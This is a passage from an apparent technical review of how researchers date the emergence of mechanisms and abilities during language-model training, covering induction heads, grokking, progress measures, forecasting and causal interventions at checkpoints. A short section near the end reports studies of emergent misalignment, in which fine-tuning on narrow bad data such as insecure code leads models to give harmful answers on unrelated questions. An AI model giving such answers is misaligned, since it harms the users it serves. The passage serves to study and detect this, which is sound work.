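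The result was different for the 2022 measure, the difference in loss between positions. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect on this measure, though the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. The 2022 account is therefore better supported for the quantity it measured than for few-shot learning in large models.

In checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, and it kept improving. Matching the dates would therefore suggest that few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads, but ablations showed that the larger models, once trained, depend much more on function-vector heads. Because the ablations were done on finished models, they don't show which heads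 produced the early gains.

Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that ended as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The changing heads may instead implement both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads. That would not explain why function-vector heads without much induction are so important. Suppressing induction heads during training could test whether the later heads need them, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that experiment to future work.

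The 15,000-step gap is also rough. It comes from eight checkpoints, and the function-vector score rises gradually, so its estimated onset depends heavily on the threshold. The estimated date of induction also varies with the method. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues tracked appeared long after step 1,000.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

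An attention sink is a head that gives much of its attention to the first token, regardless of the text. Because a head's attention weights must add up to one, this may be a way for it to do very little when it has nothing useful to retrieve. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) dated the formation of sinks and induction heads in three models. Xu is a different researcher from Xun. The models were Pythia and OLMo, each with about 1 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

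Xu divides a head's attention to the target token by its typical attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if this ratio is at least 50, which in a 256-token sequence means that between a sixth and a fifth of its attention goes to the target. The threshold for a sink is 30. The table gives the range in which each change occurred, in billions of training tokens.

| | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
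|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | By 20 |
| At least half of all heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |
| Share of sinks at the end | 57.8 per cent | 80.9 per cent | 75.8 per cent |

Induction heads clearly formed before sinks spread to half the network, but the size of the gap is much less certain. For OLMo, Xu reports that sinks took 11.5 times as many tokens as induction heads, but this ratio compares only the first checkpoint to pass each threshold. Given the ranges in the table, the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 26.

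It is also unclear whether the first induction head came before the first sink. In Pythia, 14 of 128 heads were already sinks at the first checkpoint in the main comparison with induction heads. OLMoE had both induction heads and sinks at its earliest public checkpoint. For OLMo, the paper puts the first sink at 10 billion tokens but elsewhere reports none up to 52 billion.

While testing how noisy the scores were, Xu also examined Pythia at step 1,000, where the strongest head had already reached a ratio of 125. This narrows the formation of the first induction head to between steps 512 and 1,000, or roughly 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens, which agrees with the date from Yin and Steinhardt and with the 2022 window for small models.

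The preprint describes the spread of sinks as sudden in OLMo and gradual in the other two models. In OLMo, their share rose from 7.4 to 70.3 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training, so the rise could easily have been gradual. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model, though the limitations section gives only eight for OLMoE. With one run of each model, the differences between models could also come from the random seed.

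### Heads that change roles

In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that passed the induction-head test at either the start or the end passed it at both. The two strongest induction heads at OLMoE's first checkpoint fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Tracing only the finished model's induction heads back through training would miss them.

Xu then used ablation to test whether heads that had lost the pattern still mattered. In Pythia, three early induction heads became sinks. Removing them when they first formed reduced accuracy on the copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no clear difference.

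One of the two OLMoE heads, the one that fell from 156 to 1, came to attend to the previous copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. Removing this head at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Another OLMoE head had attended to previous copies throughout training and had never shown the induction pattern, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

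This makes sense if finding the previous copy is one step in the process. Olsson and colleagues describe a mechanism like this in GPT-2, an earlier language model. One head finds the previous copy and passes on its position, and an induction head then attends to the position after it. The induction score detects only the second head.

The models seem to have become worse at copying, at least on this test, although the preprint claims that the ability was stable. Accuracy was only about 4 to 5 per cent at the end, but it must have been above 10 per cent earlier, because an ablation lowered it by 10.2 points.

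### A stronger pattern without better performance

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads by changing the training data. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise had 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the original or reverse order. The exercises became rarer during training, and models of the same size used the same amount of training computation.

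At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced induction patterns in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. In the smallest model, five of the selected heads showed the pattern after training with a mixture of forward and reverse exercises, compared with three after natural text alone. The researchers measured the heads only at the end of training, so they could not tell whether the patterns also formed sooner. At every size, the best model trained with exercises had an average score on standard few-shot tests within 0.3 points of the model trained on natural text.

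The researchers then removed the strongest induction head in each layer or, as a control, a random head in each layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on simple tasks such as capitalising words, for models trained on natural text and on the forward copying exercises.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
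|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the models trained on natural text depended more on their top induction heads. The first and third columns support this at every size, but the controls, in which random heads were removed, weaken it. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads was worse than removing random heads by 10.4 points after training on natural text and by 14.1 points after training on copying exercises. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17 per cent, which suggests the measurements are very noisy.

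Among the largest models, the natural-text model had more heads with the induction pattern, higher peaks in the early layers and better accuracy on the simple tasks, so these models are not an example of a strong pattern with little effect either. A small drop after ablation can also mean that other heads took over, since the experiment removed only one head per layer.

The clearest finding is that extra induction heads did not consistently improve few-shot performance in the smaller models. The heads may still have helped, because the exercises replaced some natural text and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have offset any benefit.

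The onset of an attention pattern is good evidence that a head has begun to attend in a particular way. If the test sequences are random, it also shows that the head isn't relying on memorised phrases. But it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the head, or that the mechanism was absent before, since other heads may partly implement it without showing the pattern. To argue that induction heads explain the rise in few-shot accuracy around step 1,000, researchers would need to remove them from checkpoints near that step.

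## Continuous measures of internal progress

A progress measure is a continuous quantity that tracks movement towards a capability while the behavioural score is still flat. It records the whole curve of a gradual change, such as the growth of an attention pattern, whereas a threshold reduces the change to a single date. Some progress measures depend on a detailed understanding of how the trained network does its task. Others, such as the number of dimensions that the activations fill, require no knowledge of the mechanism.

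### Grokking and modular addition

The best-known progress measures come from work on grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps long after its training accuracy has peaked. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in networks trained on small sets of algorithmic problems. Some networks overfitted their training items while still performing at chance on the others, then reached perfect accuracy on those after much more training.

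Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, with the whole training set at every step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

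The finished network's weights show that it adds numbers modulo 113 by treating them as angles, like positions on a clock face with 113 marks. To add 70 and 60, it adds their angles, 223.0 and 191.2 degrees, to get 414.2 degrees. This is the same position as 54.2 degrees, the mark for 17, which is the right answer because 130 − 113 = 17.

The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

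cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

Here w = 2πk/113, and k sets how fast the clock runs. The network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only when c is right. A single slow clock would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. With k = 1, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998. The network used five faster clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 18 would score about −2.

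Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Removing any of these five key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. They turned the two ablations into progress measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies, and a constant, remain in the output scores. It falls as the addition mechanism improves.
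- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training items when those waves are missing and everything else remains. It rises as the network's answers come to depend on the addition mechanism instead of memory.

These measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Flat |
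| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the mechanism formed over some 8,000 steps in which the test loss barely moved. The researchers attribute the later jump to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Once the addition mechanism works, the network can answer correctly with smaller weights than memorisation requires, and weight decay removes the memorised solution. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses two-layer networks, also describes three stages, with weight decay pruning frequencies that the final solution doesn't use.

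### Progress behind a flat loss

In grokking, a memorised solution can hide the better one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found hidden progress even in networks that had nothing to memorise, because every training batch was new. The networks received a string of random bits and had to predict whether the number of ones among a few particular bits was odd or even, without being told which bits mattered.

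If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A learner that has found only two of the three still does no better than chance, so its accuracy does not show that it is close. In most of the networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. A random search that eventually found the answer would produce much the same curve.

Several results count against random search. None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as a random search sometimes would. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and little on which examples the network saw. Barak and colleagues proved that, in certain networks, the average weight update differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the first step. Training gradually amplifies that difference. In one idealised network with many input bits, the error rate stays at or above 49 per cent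 for almost all the time before success.

Their progress measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

ρ = max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|.

This measure grew steadily while the loss was flat, and its curve looked different when the network trained on noise. Unlike restricted loss, it doesn't require the researcher to know the answer. But it shows only that some weight is moving consistently, not what the network is learning. The experiments also don't test how accurately it predicts when a new run will succeed.

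### Measures that depend on hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the finished network. A researcher watching the run at step 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep, and so could not have calculated the restricted loss. Researchers can use the measure to reconstruct the history of a completed run, but they couldn't have used it by itself to forecast that run. It works on a new run only if the new network learns the same frequencies.

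One way around this is to measure how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever they are. Nanda and colleagues also measured this, but the concentration rose most sharply during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The measure also assumes that the network will use a mechanism that relies on a few frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that this concentration was a good measure of progress for modular addition, but multiplication needed a different one.

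Researchers need a rule for turning a measure into a date, even when they can calculate the measure in advance. Restricted loss falls for thousands of steps before the jump, but its curve has an inflection point only when the jump begins, so the inflection point gives no advance warning. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general criterion for predicting when the jump will happen.

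### RankMe and the local learning coefficient

Generic measures avoid some of these problems because researchers can calculate them at any checkpoint without understanding the mechanism.

RankMe estimates how many dimensions a set of activations fills. If the activations form a matrix, its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on measure how far they extend along a series of perpendicular directions. Dividing each value by their total gives shares p_k, and

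RankMe = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

Two equal singular values give a RankMe of 2. If one of them makes up 90 per cent of their sum, RankMe falls to 1.38, because the activations lie mostly along one line.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) designed *RankMe* to compare finished image models trained without labels. A high rank was necessary for good performance but didn't guarantee it, and they advised using the measure only to compare runs of the same training method. Their results don't validate using it to follow one network's rank on one task through training.

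The local learning coefficient, usually written λ, measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a given minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so the exponent λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. Researchers often read a lower λ as a sign of a simpler solution. They estimate it by randomly changing a checkpoint's weights, with a bias towards low loss and the original weights,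 and measuring the average rise in loss. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for other changes in each stage.

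| Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer phrases and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads in the first layer come to attend to the previous token, and λ falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

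Here the first-layer pattern appeared before the second-layer one, whereas the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues showed the opposite order. The heads had also begun to interact during the second stage, by writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues say this happened before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, although attention to the previous token was already rising in some first-layer heads.

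The stages in λ coincide with the other changes rather than preceding them, and researchers can identify the stage boundaries only after the curve has left a plateau. Despite the word "Drives" in the title, the researchers leave it to future work to establish whether changes in λ cause changes in structure or behaviour. They found similar stages with other random seeds and also divided the training of a small regression model into stages. In two of the regression model's stages, λ fell while the model got worse at in-context learning on unusual inputs, so a falling λ isn't always a sign of progress.

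*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why λ might be a poor guide to when a network learns something. In its analysis of simple networks that grok, the memorising solution has a higher λ than the general one. λ therefore indicates which solution is statistically preferable, while the training procedure determines when the network moves from one to the other.

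### Rank collapse before hard tasks

Billa compared RankMe, λ and three other measures in the transformers whose behavioural onsets he had dated using a threshold of 50 per cent accuracy. Each model learned eight tasks together: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. At each checkpoint, he calculated RankMe from the final layer's activations on 200 examples of each task.

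RankMe dropped sharply between about steps 200 and 1,000 in every task and at every model size, and then recovered. The drop was largest in the layers nearest the output. Billa calls addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication "hard" because the models generally took thousands of steps to learn them. For these tasks in the smallest model, he counted how often each measure's most distinctive change came before the behavioural onset.

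| Measure | Changed before onset | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | Clear fall and recovery |
| Sharpest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Diversity of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Diversity of gradients across examples | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient | None | No distinct change to date |

At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe also came first for all three hard tasks in all six models. When he trained every model with three different seeds, it came first in all 54 cases. Across all three levels, however, in another of his analyses, it came first in 89 per cent of cases for two of the larger models. The exception is probably one-digit multiplication, which one of them learned by step 500 and the other by step 900, around the time of the collapse.

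The floor for modular arithmetic was about 2.0 at every model size, whereas the floor for multiplication rose with model size. Billa connects the 2.0 with the sine and cosine that describe a position on a circle. The match may be a coincidence, because the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies and therefore ten directions. Billa's models also reached the floor thousands of steps before they could do modular arithmetic at the middle level.

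### Does the collapse tell us anything about what comes next?

The record of 54 out of 54 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because any event in the first 1,000 steps would also have come first. The collapse was over by about step 1,000 for every task, and in the main runs no model learned a hard task at the middle level before step 2,600. The initial increase in the learning rate ended at step 1,000 in every run, so it has the same record in those runs, even though it isn't a sign that the model is about to learn multiplication.

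A useful precursor has to vary with the thing it precedes. It might come earlier in runs that learn the task earlier, or be absent from runs that never learn it. RankMe's floor correctly orders 93 per cent of pairs made up of one easy task and one hard task, but among easy tasks alone or hard tasks alone, it predicts the order of learning no better than chance.

The collapse also doesn't reliably indicate that a capability is coming at all. Billa tested Pythia on a logical-deduction task about ordering several objects, separate from his 26-item set of syllogisms. The 410-million-parameter model went through the same collapse and recovery as the 2.8-billion-parameter one, but its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent. The smallest of the small models never learned two-digit multiplication, and the count of eight cases in the table above excludes that combination of model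 and task.

In the larger Pythia model, RankMe on the deduction task reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps before the behaviour emerged. That figure appears to run from the recovery to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24 per cent. Accuracy reached 50 per cent only at step 143,000, the last checkpoint. By the criterion Billa used for the small models, the gap would be at least 142,000 steps, and the requirement of three checkpoints in a row could not be met because no checkpoints followed. He also chose this task from seven candidates because the model learned it late, which guaranteed a long gap after a collapse at step 32. He used the deduplicated version of the model, so the repeated weights in the standard version don't affect the result.

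The order even reverses if the outputs are also measured continuously. The next table shows how often RankMe reached its lowest point before the log-probability of the right answer had completed a given share of its total rise.

| Parameters | A quarter of the rise | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 1.8 million | 0 per cent | 89 per cent | 100 per cent |
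| 7.4 million | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 25.2 million | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 85 million | 0 per cent | 22 per cent | 78 per cent |

The early gains in log-probability may reflect little more than learning that an answer consists of digits. Even so, Billa's results show only that a continuous internal measure changed before an output measure with a high threshold, not that it changed before every change in the outputs.

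He also tried an intervention, freezing one of the smallest model's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. He concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

### Per-token probes and whole answers

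Billa's probes seem to give more specific evidence that information was present before the models could use it. At the last checkpoint before each behavioural onset, he trained a probe on the final layer to predict the next token of the correct answer. These are the proportions correct for the smallest model at the middle level of difficulty.

| Task | Model's whole answers | Probe's individual tokens |
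|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Reversing | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Comparing | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Parity | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Sorting | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Addition | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Multiplication | 0.44 | 0.76 |

One column gives the probe's accuracy per digit, and the other gives the share of the model's answers that are completely right. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits. If errors on different digits are independent, 75 per cent accuracy per digit gets 56 per cent of two-digit answers and 42 per cent of three-digit answers completely right. If the numbers are drawn evenly from 10 to 99, 60 per cent of the sums have three digits, so the expected score is about 48 per cent. The model scored 43 per cent, which under the same assumptions corresponds to about 72 per cent accuracy per digit, only 3 points below the probe.

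The model's per-token accuracy would settle this, but the paper gives only whole-answer accuracy and the average log-probability of the correct tokens. If the model tended to get all the digits right or all of them wrong, its per-token accuracy would be closer to 43 per cent and the gap would be real.

For parity, the answer format could account for most of the probe's score. The models spell out "ODD" or "EVEN" letter by letter. If the probe is scored on every letter and has access to the earlier letters of the correct answer, it can pick the first letter at random, get the rest right and still score six out of seven, or 86 per cent. The smallest model's probe scored 87 per cent. Billa warns that high scores on an untrained network, as in the comparison task, reflect what the probe can learn from the input.

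The evidence from other tasks is stronger. Copying five digits with 81 per cent accuracy on each would give about 35 per cent of answers entirely right, but the model got none. Most of the modular-arithmetic answers have only one digit, so length can't explain much of the difference between 0.79 and 0.46. A probe on the untrained network is still needed to show how much of each score came from training. The samples are also small, with about 40 of the 200 examples held out for testing.

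None of these comparisons measures a lag. In most rows the model was already answering more than 40 per cent of the questions correctly, and it passed 50 per cent at the next checkpoint, which at that stage of training came only 100 steps later.

### What a forecast requires

A precursor is an internal event that comes before the behavioural onset. A forecast is a prediction of when the behaviour will appear, and sometimes of whether it will appear at all. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives four requirements for turning a precursor into a forecast. The warning must arrive early enough to be useful, and its false-alarm rate must be measured on runs that never acquire the ability. The forecast must have a stated margin of error, and the whole rule must be fixed before anyone applies it to new runs.

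He tested this on induction, using how strongly first-layer heads attend to the previous token as the warning sign. This measure is based on the mechanism, but unlike restricted loss it doesn't depend on details of the finished run, because researchers already knew from other models that an induction head usually needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds on an artificial language with repeated passages. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the models learned to use the repetition. Models whose previous-token heads formed earlier also tended to learn this earlier (rank correlation 0.977), and the formation of these heads gave a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

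The onset came at a fairly similar step in every run, so predicting step 6,525 for all of them would never be wrong by more than 875 steps. The precursor narrowed this to a 300-step interval, which contained the onset in all 15 held-out runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the interval also contained the onset in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

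To measure false alarms, Howe trained 10 models on text without repetition and 5 models with only one layer. None of them could learn induction, and none set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. In 10 runs that could not learn induction in this language, the alarm went off every time. The precursor tracked the formation of the first-layer head, which had happened to coincide with learning induction in the earlier language. A stricter rule, which also required some early improvement at copying, produced no false alarms in the 10 runs and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. With only 10 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 25 per cent.

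The 975-step interval changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the warning came at a fairly constant 84 per cent or so of the time to onset, and a rule based on that fraction passed a further test on five runs. By that rule, a head that formed at step 5,000 would imply an onset near step 5,950. These results cover only small models and an ability whose mechanism was already known.

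Howe confirmed in public models that previous-token heads appear before induction. At 1.07 billion tokens, the five Pythia models he examined had previous-token heads but no induction, and by the next checkpoint they had both. Because all five changed at the same checkpoint, Howe could not test whether a precursor predicts the timing of induction in individual runs.

Forecasts based on generic measures have a more mixed record in grokking. In 466 runs, Howe found that the overall size of the weights gave early warning under ordinary conditions, but the median warning dropped to zero when experimenters held that size fixed. Another measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs and turned out to reflect largely the experimenters' intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

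Other studies report signals that appear long before grokking, but test them less completely. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a measure related to RankMe that explains about half the variation in the time left before grokking. On average, its predictions came within 20 per cent of the right date about 12,000 steps in advance. But the formula was fitted only to runs that grokked, so its accuracy doesn't measure how often it would give false alarms. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the curvature of the loss began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy did. Boosting the curvature did not make grokking come sooner, so the rise may accompany grokking without causing it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026)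 includes runs that never grokked, and cautions that its signal can be high in those too. Its main test has 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 8 percentage points.

### A contested transition during fine-tuning

Early warnings from internal measures would be useful during fine-tuning, which can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. If an internal change reliably came before the harmful answers, developers could stop training before they appeared.

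Behavioural tests alone can show a lag between learning a narrow task and becoming misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several families of models for 40 steps and tested a series of checkpoints for both effects. On average, the models had completed 93 per cent of their learning on the narrow task before misaligned answers appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the performance on the task. The lag doesn't make success on the narrow task a good warning of misalignment, because the average covers only runs that became misaligned.

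Evidence for an internal warning is weaker. In contrast to work from 2025, the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible change in the model's representations that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. The behavioural date was also unreliable. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, further fine-tuning could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. Matching an internal change to the original, apparently instant recovery would have meant dating it against an artefact of the training data.

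## Ablation, patching and steering at saved checkpoints

Probes, attention scores and progress measures leave a network as it is, so none of them can show that its output depends on what they measure. To date that dependence, researchers repeat one intervention throughout training:

1. Using one set of prompts, they choose what to change: a group of heads, the activations at one token, or a direction.
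2. They make the same change at every checkpoint, on different prompts, and record its average effect on the right answer's score.
3. They make random changes of the same size in the same place, to find out how much any disturbance of that kind would do.
4. They date the causal onset to the first checkpoint at which the real effect exceeds the random ones by a stated margin and keeps doing so afterwards.

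A common way to make the comparison is to compute z = (e − μ)/σ, where e is the effect of the real change, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. If the real change raises the score by 0.5, and random changes raise it by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, then z is 2. A random change gives a z above 2 or below −2 about 4.6 per cent of the time. Over eight independent checkpoints, the chance of this happening at least once is 31 per cent, so a single significant checkpoint is a poor basis for dating the onset.

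### Necessity, sufficiency and control

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component, patching tests whether changing a component is enough by itself to change the output, and steering tests whether a researcher can control the output through a chosen direction. The three can give different dates for the same mechanism.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used ablation, patching and steering on finished models. Their prompts pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

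In a model with 4 billion parameters, ablating 20 heads that look up the labels lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating any one of the 20 alone lowered it by at most 0.09, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time might have concluded that none mattered. For the patching test, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one example with a sentence of the opposite kind but kept the label, which lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Copying only the 20 heads' outputs from the altered prompt into the original lowered it by 1.08, or 60 per cent of the full effect. For steering, they used a direction that signals that some label has already appeared twice. In a smaller model from the same family, adding this direction to prompts without repeats raised the margin by 0.95 nats, compared with 0.02 for a random direction of the same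 length.

Some patches succeed regardless of what the network has learned. Suppose two prompts differ only in their label tokens, and a researcher copies everything that other tokens can receive from those positions, at every layer, from one prompt into the other. At the first layer, every other token then receives exactly what it would have received in the source prompt, so it computes the same result. The same holds at each later layer, up to the output. Gao and Gao point out that this is true even for a network with random weights. Such a patch would put the causal onset at step 0, so only patches restricted to certain layers or components are informative for dating.

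The choice of replacement can similarly make an ablation misleading. Gao and Gao kept a named set of heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average on ordinary text. The margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but it also fell to −0.83 when they kept a random set and to −0.82 when they kept no heads, so they could not use the test to tell a good set from a bad one. They could once they took the averages from prompts of the same kind with the same labels. Activations change during training, so researchers comparing checkpoints also need to recalculate these averages for each one.

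### Steering along the probe's direction in Pythia

Xun made the most systematic attempt to compare when steering becomes effective with the dates given by the other measures. He preregistered his analysis and applied it to six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints. The tasks fell into four families: a plain contrast between answers, a version with distracting cues, one in which the right answer went against a learned preference, and one with interference from related but wrong material.

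He scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes scored at least 0.99 on the development items at every model size. The models' own outputs, scored in the same way, improved much later. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, their AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.968 at 2.8 billion parameters, from 0.569 to 0.896 at 6.9 billion and from 0.524 to 0.909 at 12 billion.

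Xun describes this improvement as coming later in larger models, but his figures don't show a steady trend. If onset means passing 0.6 and staying above it, it comes at step 32,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model, step 8,000 in the 2.8-billion model, and step 16,000 in both the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models.

To test whether the probe's direction controls the answer, he shifted the activations at the probe's layer by a length of 1 along that direction, and compared the effect on the right answer's score with the effect of equally long shifts in random directions. The table gives the resulting z-scores for each training step and model size.

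| Step | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | −2.68 | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | −2.65 | −0.57 | −2.48 | −0.55 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
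| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

In 43 of the 48 cells, the push had no more effect than a random one. It did harm in four cells, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That benefit was gone by the next checkpoint.

Five of the 48 cells are beyond ±2, which is not many given that chance alone would put about two there. The evidence for early harm seems stronger, because all 12 cells at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative. If each cell were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, that would happen once in 4,096 times, though neighbouring checkpoints of one model aren't independent and nobody had predicted the pattern. From step 4,000 onwards, 21 of 36 cells are positive and the average is only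 0.27.

The study therefore found no causal onset for helpful steering in any Pythia model. Representations along these directions never reliably became causal, although the preprint's subtitle describes them as becoming readable "before they become causal". The results give only an early date when a probe could read the information and a later date when the outputs improved.

Both of Xun's registered hypotheses were indeterminate. The first concerned whether onsets move with model size, and the estimated slope was 0.24 (95 per cent interval −0.60 to 0.87). The second concerned whether each size shows a consistent trend over training. Three sizes did and three didn't, and one of the three that did qualified by less than a hundred-billionth. Xun rightly followed his own rules and did not claim a law.

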